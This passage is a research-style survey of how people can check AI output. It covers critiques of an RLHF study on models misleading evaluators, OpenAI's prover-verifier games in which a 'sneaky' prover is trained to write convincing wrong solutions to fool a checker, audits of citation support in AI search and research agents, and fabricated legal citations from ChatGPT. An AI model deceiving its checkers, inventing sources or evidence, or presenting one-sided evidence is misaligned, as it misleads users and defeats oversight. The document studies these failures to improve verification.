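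Later work cast serious doubt on the question-answering experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passages, so the model in training had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages in one of the two question-answering settings and also switched to a newer model that reasoned step by step, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

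*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply in which the original team stands by its claim and argues that real evaluators with little time can't check long passages either. This is a fair point about the evaluators, but it doesn't explain why the model should see only the beginning of a passage during training. The critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so the original figures still show that people can become much worse at spotting a model's errors after such training, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training has an effect of this size. The result for programs is less affected, because the cuts shortened only about 30% of the problem descriptions, and the critics doubt that this explains most of the effect.

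Other evidence suggests the general worry is justified. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the top rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading. The researchers didn't measure whether readers missed particular errors, so the result doesn't give a false acceptance rate.

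If a developer trains the next version of a model on readers' approval, readers who found 80% of the old version's errors may find a smaller share of the new version's, even if the new version makes fewer mistakes. Developers can instead reward solutions whose errors are easy to find.

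## Training models to write solutions that weaker checkers can follow

*Legibility* is how easily a human or machine checker can tell whether a written solution is correct. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (July 2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to train models for it. They had a large model write solutions to school mathematics problems and a much smaller model judge them. The small model stood in for a human reader because developers can consult it far more often than they can consult people. The team wanted to know whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check.

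### Helpful and sneaky provers

The method adapts a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. One player, the prover, writes a solution. The other, the verifier, acts as the checker and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call a prover checkable if two conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** for every problem, the prover writes a correct solution and the checker accepts it.
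- **Soundness:** the checker rejects every wrong solution that any prover from the same family of models could write.

This version of completeness is stricter than the usual one because it fails whenever the prover gets a problem wrong. The soundness condition doesn't cover more capable models built later, which makes it weaker than usual. Neural networks never meet either condition perfectly, so the team aimed for a prover that is usually right and a checker that accepts most of the prover's correct solutions and few of the wrong ones written to fool the checker.

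The prover trained on half of a set of school word problems with known answers, and the checker trained on the other half. In each round, the checker first learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones to the same problem. The prover then trained while randomly instructed to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the checker, and in the sneaky role, for wrong solutions that did. The next round started again from the original models, but the checker also trained on the latest sneaky solutions so that the same tricks would no longer fool it.

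OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover worked out Shawna's age correctly but then wrote 5 × 9 = 36. By round 3, it was multiplying Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. All the arithmetic in that solution is right, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

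The reward for a solution is

R = c × r × V′ if V′ is positive, and R = −1 otherwise.

Here c is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and r is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. V′ is the checker's score minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the problem in that role, with the attempt itself included in the average. For example:

| Solution | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
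|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correct or wrong | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct solution that fails to convince the checker can therefore earn less than a convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward deliberately. They also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the checkers did not become steadily harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the two roles drifted into different styles, so the checker could recognise a sneaky solution by its style without checking the mathematics. A very small model could tell the two roles apart throughout training with the correctness-first reward, but with the reward they chose, it did little better than chance by the last round.

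Kirchner and colleagues also prove that any equilibrium of an idealised game satisfies both conditions. The checker commits to a strategy first and the provers respond as well as they can, so the sneaky prover would exploit any wrong solution that the checker accepted. The proof assumes that the provers can produce any solution. Nothing guarantees that training real models will reach an equilibrium.

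### Solutions that people had 45 seconds to judge

For comparison, the team trained the same large model solely for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

In the main study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and they gave almost 16,000 verdicts on an even mix of correct and incorrect solutions. Training the model for correctness alone made the contractors slower and less accurate. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from less heavily trained models. Accuracy fell most on problems the model could not solve reliably, where readers most need to catch mistakes.

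Checkability training instead made the contractors faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they were as good at judging the helpful prover's solutions as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The helpful prover also solved more problems than the starting model, but it gained only half as much as the model trained for correctness alone, a shortfall called the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained for correctness alone.

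Whether legibility is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often readers err. Suppose they misjudge 20% of legible solutions and 40% of illegible ones. Out of 1,000 legible solutions, of which 600 are correct, they accept 480 correct and 80 wrong ones. Out of 1,000 illegible solutions, of which 800 are correct, they also accept 480 correct and 80 wrong ones, so the lost accuracy cancels the whole benefit of legibility. If both error rates were half as high, the illegible solutions would be the better choice, because readers would accept 640 correct ones instead of 540, with 40 wrong ones in either case. At the original error rates, a model that was legible and also right 80% of the time would do much better than either, with 640 correct and 40 wrong solutions accepted.

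The 45-second time limit may exaggerate the harm from training for correctness alone. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, undergraduates with no time limit took about 65 seconds on average to check a short solution in plain text. A contractor with only 45 seconds may fail to finish a solution that works through the problem three times, even if every line is clear. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the solution in OpenAI's published example also grew longer under checkability training.

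The paper's abstract also states that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. That claim rests on a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the trend. The main study left out the sneaky prover, and its wrong solutions were ordinary mistakes, so it can't show how often people would accept a solution written to deceive them.

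The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model given different instructions, so a developer who released the helpful prover would also release a model extensively trained to write convincing wrong solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky solutions to train models that look for errors, which would not require releasing the prover.

### How capable the checker should be

The team varied the size of the checker, measured by the computing power used for its initial training.

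| Checker's computing power relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The helpful prover improved, and the sneaky prover found it harder to fool the checker |
| Equal | Accurate but poorly legible solutions, and a checker that did not become harder to fool |

With the smallest checker, the prover wrote a solution to the problem about Shawna's father that repeatedly said it would define "some useful concepts", calculated that 3 × 5 = 190 and concluded that the answer was 385 dollars. A checker this weak may be unable to tell mathematics from nonsense. At the other extreme, a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a checker that closely resembles it. Kirchner and colleagues do not rule out that better training settings would have helped in both cases. Their human data for the equal-sized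 checker also come from the flawed pilot.

Among the checker sizes that worked, larger checkers were harder to fool. The team trained separate provers only to fool the checkers, using three kinds of attack. After the first round, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a checker with 1/100 of the prover's computing power. Two of the attacks kept working for several more rounds against a checker with 1/1,000 of the prover's computing power.

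Developers can choose the size of a model but not the ability of a human reader. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that a model working near the limit of its competence may reject good arguments as well as miss flaws in bad ones. The same is presumably true of people, so a checker that is a good stand-in for them on school problems may be a poor one on harder problems.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

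Kirchner and colleagues thought their experiment might overstate how much accuracy is lost by training for legibility, because the prover had to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text. They suggested training one model to solve problems and another to turn the first model's work into a legible solution.

In 2026, Kim and Lee trained a solver for correctness alone, then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's working in a form that convinces a smaller checker. In the faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's final answer, which is all that "faithful" means here. In the sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and must argue for a different one. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

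| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's rerun of the original game | 22.3% |

Translation seems to remove the legibility tax, the accuracy lost by making solutions easier to check, but the design almost guarantees this. The translator is given the solver's final answer and told to end with it, which it did 99.8% of the time, so accuracy could hardly fall. It remains unclear whether the translations are easier to check, and Kim and Lee did not test them on people.

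One of their own examples gives reason for doubt. The problem is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. Before training, the translator calculated 3 × 42 = 126, added 42 and answered 168. After eight rounds of training, it calculated 126 and then answered 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky version from the same round also calculates 126, but gives that as the answer. A reader can tell which is right only by working out the missing step, so on this problem training made the solution shorter but harder to check.

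The 22.3% for the original game probably overstates the tax. Kim and Lee used small, older models and stopped that training after four rounds. They also had the prover write its proof without doing any rough work first, which they say may have been another main cause of the low score.

A translator also has to handle wrong solutions, which Kim and Lee's solver produced on 43% of the test problems. A good translation would make the mistake easier to see. But in the theoretical version of their game, the faithful translator gets a higher reward for making the wrong answer convincing, and they note that it then does the same job as the sneaky translator. Their experiments removed that bonus, but the lowest reward still went to translations that the checker found less convincing than average.

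### Does legibility have to cost accuracy?

Other researchers have added a reward for clear reasoning without using a sneaky prover, and found little or no loss of accuracy. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured whether a model's written reasoning is enough to determine its answer. They deleted the answer from the reasoning and asked another model to infer it twice, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two results agree.

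Training a small model only for correct answers made its reasoning less sufficient on 17 of 40 tasks. On some of them, the model described a general plan but carried out none of the steps. When Yu and colleagues also rewarded sufficiency, it rose and accuracy stayed about the same. On eight tasks where sufficiency had been close to zero, training the model first on a few dozen worked examples from a stronger model raised both sufficiency and accuracy. Sufficiency is seriously limited as a test of legibility because it measures whether the steps are written out, so a clearly written wrong solution can score as well as a correct one. A reader still has to find any errors in the steps.

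In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut off a large model's solution at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and had a smaller model finish it. The large model earned extra reward if the smaller one reached the right answer. This incentive for clarity raised accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems, to 92.0%, compared with 89.4% after training on correct answers alone. Accuracy also rose on three harder sets of mathematics problems. But Lee and colleagues did not measure whether anyone found errors more easily, and being able to continue a solution may not help a reader notice its mistakes.

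The link between weaker models' ability to continue a model's reasoning and their ability to check it seems to depend on the subject. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, compared the reasoning of 12 existing models by how well weaker models could continue it. On mathematics problems, small checkers judged the reasoning more accurately if it came from a model that scored well on this measure. On graduate-level science questions, the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because the checkers lacked the relevant knowledge, and clear writing can't make up for that.

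Roytburg and colleagues also found a weak tendency for more accurate models to be harder to follow (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh out of 12 for helping weaker models. Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the next most accurate, came first, so a model can be both accurate and easy to follow. None of the 12 rankings involved human readers.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that a model must give up some accuracy to stay readable. They prove that limiting how far a model can drift from human language also limits the reward it can earn for correct answers. But their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that never did would count as having drifted infinitely far from human language, even if it wrote clear English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge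 that the drift can come entirely from the answers, and that the theorem does not show how much accuracy a model would lose in practice under a given limit. They have not yet tested the theorem in experiments.

Their experiments support a narrower claim. In two of three small models, training on correct answers alone made the reasoning harder for other models to follow than training on worked examples did. They also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose attempt to stop a model from switching between English and Chinese in its reasoning made the text more readable but reduced performance. These results concern a model's rough work, and a separate write-up like Kim and Lee's might avoid the loss in performance.

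### Beyond school problems with known answers

Training a model to write checkable solutions requires problems with known answers, because the checker's training and the prover's reward both depend on whether each solution is correct. Developers have the answers to school problems but not to open research questions, where readers would most want help. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on a wide range of problems with known answers would also write legibly about others, but they trained on only one kind of problem and did not test this. They also judged solutions only by their final answers, so a solution in which two mistakes cancelled out counted as correct.

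The problems were also very easy by current standards. Lee and colleagues' model gets 92% of such problems right with 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. A school solution has a handful of steps in a predictable order, and a reader can check most of them with arithmetic. Readers of research mathematics need more than steps they can check. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes the record of AI tools at explaining proofs as decidedly mixed, because their texts often fail to relate a result to earlier work or to give an overview that would help a reader decide whether to continue. A checker trained only to predict whether the answer is right is unlikely to reward a text for doing either.

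*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) finds that AI systems tend to rebuild arguments from basic facts where mathematicians would cite a known theorem. This may suit a small model that does not know the theorem, but it makes the proof longer for an expert who does. The paper suggests rewarding citations during training and notes that readers can learn to expect the pattern.

The prover may also learn to convince the small model in ways that don't help people. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that the benefits carried over to human readers at all. In another version of the training, they rewarded the prover only for convincing the checker, whether or not the solution was correct. The checkers became harder to fool in several tests. People's accuracy did not change significantly, although this result also comes from the flawed pilot. *VeriLogic* (2026) has a model state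 its logical steps in a form that a program can check, which avoids relying on a small model's judgment. This works only for reasoning that the model can put into formal terms.

For ordinary prose, developers can check whether the small model is still a good stand-in for human readers by testing people on both honest mistakes and sneaky solutions during training. This need not be expensive. At 45 seconds each, the 16,000 verdicts in OpenAI's main study would have taken the contractors at most 200 hours.

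## Whether cited sources support AI answers

A reader can check a derivation from the text alone, but checking when a tram line opened or what it cost requires an outside source. For facts like these, AI systems give citations, usually links to web pages. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, include such links and have 2.5 billion monthly users, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). Research agents, which search the web at length and then write a report, may attach more than a hundred links to one answer.

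A citation gives the reader good reason to believe a statement only if all of the following hold:

- The source exists.
- The reader can open it.
- It supports the sentence that cites it.
- It is representative of the evidence on the question.
- It is itself reliable.

A program can easily test whether a link opens, but someone has to read the source to judge whether it supports the answer. They also have to know the other evidence to judge whether the source is representative.

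### Citation recall and precision

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined two measures of support that later audits have adopted. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their statement. A statement counts as supported if a reader would agree with it when it began "According to the cited pages". Recall includes every statement about the outside world, even an obvious one, so a statement without a citation lowers it.

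Suppose someone asks how a city's new tram has worked out and gets five sentences with six citations, A to F.

| Sentence | Citations | What the sources contain |
|---|---|---|
| The tram opened in 2019. | A | A gives this date. |
| It cost $400 million and carries 30,000 people a day. | B, C | B gives the cost, and C gives the number of passengers. |
| It has cut car traffic in the city by 12%. | D | D reports a 12% fall on one street. |
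| Shops along the route have gained customers. | E, F | E reports this. F describes the tram but does not mention shops. |
| Most residents want a second line. | None | |

The citations fully support three of the five sentences, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations count (A, B, C and E), so precision is 67%. B and C each cover only half of their sentence, but together they cover all of it. D does not count because a fall on one street does not show a fall across the city.

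Either figure is easy to improve without learning more about the tram. Deleting the sentence about residents raises recall to 75%, and deleting F raises precision to 80%. Liu and colleagues note that an answer citing every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall and low precision.

"Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines" reports a test of four AI search engines in early 2023, in which 34 people judged each engine's answers to 1,450 queries. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Only 11.1% of YouChat's sentences were fully supported, compared with an average of 65% for the other three systems. The systems whose answers people rated as more useful had a lower percentage of supporting citations. A plausible explanation is that copying from sources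 makes citations more accurate but answers less useful, though four systems are too few to establish a general rule. Bing Chat, whose citations were the most accurate, often copied from its sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied accurate statements about biological evolution that didn't help answer the question.

### Links to pages that do not exist

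In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether links from ten models and research agents opened. They looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, because a link with an archived copy must once have worked and one without a copy probably never existed. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead, and 3% to 13% were dead and had no archived copy. Google's research agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate of both and averaged 113 links per question. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent had once worked.

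The true share of invented links could be higher or lower than the figures Rao and colleagues report. They call their figures lower bounds, but their count of invented links includes real pages that the archive never saved.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When three newer models could run a link-checking program while they worked, the share of dead links in their answers fell below 1% (from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1). The program could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. The fix also needs a capable model, since the much smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the program had already flagged.

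Because of dead links, reported citation accuracy can also overstate how many citations a reader can confirm. Rao and colleagues report that citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench, a set of research tasks, ranges from 78% to 94%, but the benchmark assumes the links open. If 90% of the pages that open support their statements and 13% of links are dead, a reader can confirm only about 78% of the citations (0.90 × 0.87).

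### Audits of newer systems

A working link may still lead to a page that does not support the sentence citing it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports and used an AI judge to compare each statement with the cited page. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported the statements much less often.

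Four other audits measured support in different settings. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine AI search tools and research agents. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) split the overviews for popular US searches into 98,020 claims. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three leading open-source research agents, and *OpenBioRQ* (2026) covered citations in answers to biomedical research questions.

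| Audit | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Citations that support their statement | 31% to 79%, depending on the system |
| Onweller and colleagues | Statements whose facts the cited page supports | 39% to 77% for the 11 leading models |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Support from cited papers that exist | 37% support the claim, 47% support part of it, and 16% are the wrong paper |
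| Xu and colleagues | Claims that the cited pages support | 89% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentences that their citations support | 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% for the three agents |

The abstract of *DeepTRACE* gives a range of 40% to 80%, but its results include 31% for GPT-5's web search.

Much of the spread probably comes from differences in task and method. An AI Overview is a short answer to a popular search, while a research agent has to combine many pages. Onweller and colleagues also used strict rules. Their judge compared each page with the whole statement, so sources B and C in the tram example would both fail. They counted a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, although it may have applied only to the sentence it followed. To test whether a page was on topic, they cut it to 5,000 characters. If they also did this when checking facts, claims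 supported only further down a long page would have looked unsupported.

Whether partial support counts matters even more. In *OpenBioRQ*, the share of good citations is 37% if only full support counts, and 84% if partial support does too. *CompareDR* (2026), another benchmark for research reports, has strict instructions for its judge. A source that supports one part of a claim gives only partial support, and the judge must preserve conditions, dates and denominators. Source D would fail that test because the answer dropped the words "on one street".

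Most of these audits relied on AI judges, which also make mistakes. In *OpenBioRQ*, two judges gave different estimates of the share of wrong papers, 15.9% and 10.6%. Models have also improved since these audits, so current error rates may be lower. Even so, the error rates the audits found are far too high for a reader to treat a citation as proof that the source supports the claim.

Onweller and colleagues varied the number of searches and other tool calls that two models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of facts that the cited pages supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The pages were still on topic, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed the decline.

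### How a real source ends up behind the wrong claim

Many search systems turn a query and each passage into lists of numbers and select the passages whose numbers are most similar to the query's. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, point out that this method finds passages on the same topic regardless of what they conclude. A search for "trams bring customers to shops" may return a study that found no such effect, because the study uses nearly the same words. If the model cites that study for the claim, the source is real and relevant but contradicts the claim.

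The text may also change on its way into the answer. In a typical research agent, one model reads pages, another combines the findings into notes, and a third writes the report. The second model might shorten "car traffic on Station Street fell by 12%" to "car traffic fell by 12%", and the third might then add "in the city". Each change is small, but the cited page no longer supports the final claim.

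Hirsch and colleagues looked for the step where such errors arise by comparing each model's output with its own input. Models that handled one page at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the items sampled. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the model that combined pages into notes made mistakes in 71% of its sentences. But the model that wrote AI-Q's final reports introduced 85% of the errors in them. Most of these were missing or incomplete citations, or statements based on uncited notes, and about 30% were claims that the model's input did not support. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often cited a real source for a precise statistic it had invented.

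Two simple changes to AI-Q each seemed to improve recall, which rose from 64.5% to about 70% on 50 questions. One gave the writer extracts from the original pages instead of notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. The standard errors are about four percentage points, so chance may explain some of the gain.

A model can also write a sentence from memory and add a citation that looks suitable. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes an experiment by van Dort and Heuss, who found that a model's decision to attach a citation can be separated from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A suitable citation is therefore no evidence that the model used the source. As with a derivation, this need not matter to a reader who confirms that the source supports the sentence.

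### Accurate citations in a misleading answer

None of these audits tests the whole chain, and most check only whether the cited sources support the claims. Suppose twelve studies have measured sales in shops near new tram lines. Three found an increase, seven found no change and two found a fall. An answer describes the three favourable studies correctly, links to each and mentions no others. Its citation recall and precision are both 100%, and a reader who opens every link will find no errors but will still be misled about how tram lines affect sales.

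Recall and precision cannot detect omissions because they are calculated only from the statements and citations in the answer. The reader has to search for any omitted studies, which is much of the work the answer was supposed to save. *Does the Citation Matter?* mentions an audit in which most AI Overviews on baby care and pregnancy left out basic medical safeguards.

The wording of a question can lead an AI to select evidence for only one side. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues included 168 debate questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" They called an answer one-sided if it lacked either statements supporting the view in the question or statements opposing it. Among the research agents, the share of one-sided answers ranged from 55% for GPT-5 to 95% for Microsoft's Copilot. This measure is crude, because a single opposing sentence is enough to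 pass, and on some questions nearly all the evidence supports one side. Stronger evidence is that GPT-5's agent gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question. A reader can check for this by asking the opposite question and comparing the sources.

A source can also fully support a sentence and still be wrong. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that researchers invented a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, although similar attempts on other topics mostly failed. More credible sources would not be enough to fix citations. Xu and colleagues found that the sites in AI Overviews were more credible on average than the other first-page results, but that a site's credibility was only weakly related to whether the page supported the claim.

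### Tying each statement to a passage

In the *DeepTRACE* audit, GPT-5's research agent wrote about 142 statements per answer with 1.4 citations each, or roughly 200 citations. At one minute per citation, a reader would need more than three hours to check them all. Checking ten at random is more practical. If 20% of the citations are bad, the reader has an 89% chance of finding at least one of them.

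A *claim-level record* would make each check faster by storing the exact passage meant to support a statement, along with a dated copy of the page. The reader would then only have to compare the statement with a short passage. A program can confirm that the passage appears word for word in the source. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a test on clinical claims, Gemini 3.8 Flash supplied quotes that passed this check for all of its 612 claims, Claude Opus 5 for 98% of its 658, and the older GPT-4.1 mini for at most 63%.

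Checking that a quote appears in its source confirms the wording, but the quote can still mislead without its context. For example, "Car traffic fell by 12%" may be an exact quote from a page whose previous sentence limits the claim to Station Street. Hirsch and colleagues examined extracts from two systems and found that 4% in one and 6% in the other had lost necessary context.

Rasheed and colleagues want the records to include evidence both for and against a claim. They propose judging research agents by how many claims have linked evidence, whether that evidence holds up, whether conflicts are visible and how much effort an audit takes. This would help with the tram studies if the agent had found all twelve, but a record cannot show conflicts the agent never found.

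Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, deal with a narrower kind of omission, such as recommending a product on the strength of a review without mentioning that the seller paid the reviewer. Their record has four entries, each 1 for yes or 0 for no: the source has a relationship with the subject (I), the answer adopts its claim (A), the relationship matters to how a reader should take the claim (M), and the answer discloses it (D). The program reports an omission if

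I × A × M × (1 − D) = 1.

If any entry is unknown, the case stays undecided, so missing evidence never counts as proof of independence. The program handled all 81 combinations of yes, no and unknown correctly. This shows only that the program follows its rules, because Zhou and colleagues supplied the entries and did not test whether people or models can fill them in from real web pages.

Outsiders also need to know which sources a system found but did not use. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Of these, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or logs needed to repeat a run. Without a log of the searches, an auditor can check every citation in a report and still not know whether the system found contrary evidence and left it out.

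## Invented citations in court filings and the reasons people skip checks

Confirming that a source exists is the easiest check on any citation, yet lawyers have repeatedly filed citations without doing it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six court decisions that it had invented. Searching a legal database for any of them would have exposed the problem. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that when the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the decisions, the two lawyers stood by them and supplied what they said were copies. ChatGPT had written those too. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly for defending the fake cases instead of correcting the record.

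Castel attached one of the invented decisions to the ruling as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, imported the fake decision's full text and added links, some of which led to other fake cases. Both publishers removed the text within days, but until then it was in the databases that lawyers use to check citations.

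### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started collecting such cases in a database in 2025. It had about 160 by July 1, 2025, and 712 by the end of December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

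An entry is a decision in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI, usually a fake citation. Charlotin also includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Many entries record only a warning. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 1,492 American entries in October. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the entries involving lawyers were marked as leading to a professional sanction.

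The database misses fake citations that nobody noticed and those that courts handled without writing about them. Nobody knows how many filings use AI, so we can't calculate an error rate from the count. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered, but the data can't show whether that is right.

New cases seem to have become less common during 2026. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. The database now has 944 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than it had at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have added many of them later. The newest figures will probably rise in the same way, which may erase part of the decline.

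Charlotin credits better AI models for the decline. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, found no steady improvement in earlier free versions of ChatGPT. They gave eight generations of models about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than some earlier models. Stronger models have come out since, so both claims could be correct.

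### Research tools made for lawyers

Legal publishers sell AI tools that search real case law before they answer. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article in which Magesh and colleagues found that such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, gave false or misgrounded answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. A misgrounded answer cites a source that does not support it. The tools have changed since the test.

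Evidence on newer tools comes mostly from court cases. In April 2026, a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains with products from trusted legal companies, in a case where a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. Vaquill found 117 American entries involving lawyers that named the AI tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of them named a product sold to lawyers. Such products therefore still contribute to errors, but these counts can't be used to estimate how often. Companies' own claims are a poor substitute for independent tests. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that Charlotin compared the companies' past and present marketing and found that most had exaggerated how well they prevented hallucinations and later backed down, at least implicitly.

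### Why people skip a cheap check

Anyone can look up a case for free on CourtListener, a public collection of American court records, so cost alone does not explain why lawyers file invented cases. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. About half of the firms were lawyers working alone, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Small firms may be common in the sample because there are so many of them. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads, illness, family duties and reliance on the work of colleagues or assistants. In many cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could be wrong.

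A citation can itself make people less careful. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. The researchers gave some participants links from a web search on the answer, and gave others links picked at random from those for other people's questions.

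Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points after adjustment for participants' backgrounds, and random ones by about 0.13. The evidence is weak for Ding and colleagues' conclusion that even random citations increase trust. The gain is tiny, and the analysis treats ten ratings by the same person as if they came from ten different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The evidence that citations in general raise trust is stronger.

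Participants checked the citations of only 193 out of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. A "check" meant moving the mouse over a number to see the web address, so participants may have read the sources even less often. They gave lower ratings to answers they checked, perhaps because people check when they already have doubts. Those who checked a random link did not trust the next answers any less.

People report checking much more often than this. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes and 24% said they rarely or never did. The two studies are compatible, since someone who checks one answer in ten does check sometimes. People may also overstate how often they check because they think they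 should.

Respondents who skipped checks said that the task was unimportant, that they trusted AI, or that checking took too long. One wrote that checking "seems to defeat the purpose of AI". Some stopped checking after a run of good answers. About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious, which Kelley and colleagues consider risky because some errors are hard to spot. An invented case usually looks like a real one, with plausible parties, a court and a date. A New York lawyer whose appeal papers contained 23 fake citations told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. The fakes would have been easy to overlook among so many real cases.

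### When checking pays for a lawyer

A check is worth making when it prevents more expected loss than it costs. Suppose a lawyer can look up all 20 citations in a brief in an hour, worth $300, and that doing so finds every invented case. Suppose also that filing a brief with an invented case costs the lawyer $2,500 on average, allowing for the chance that nobody notices.

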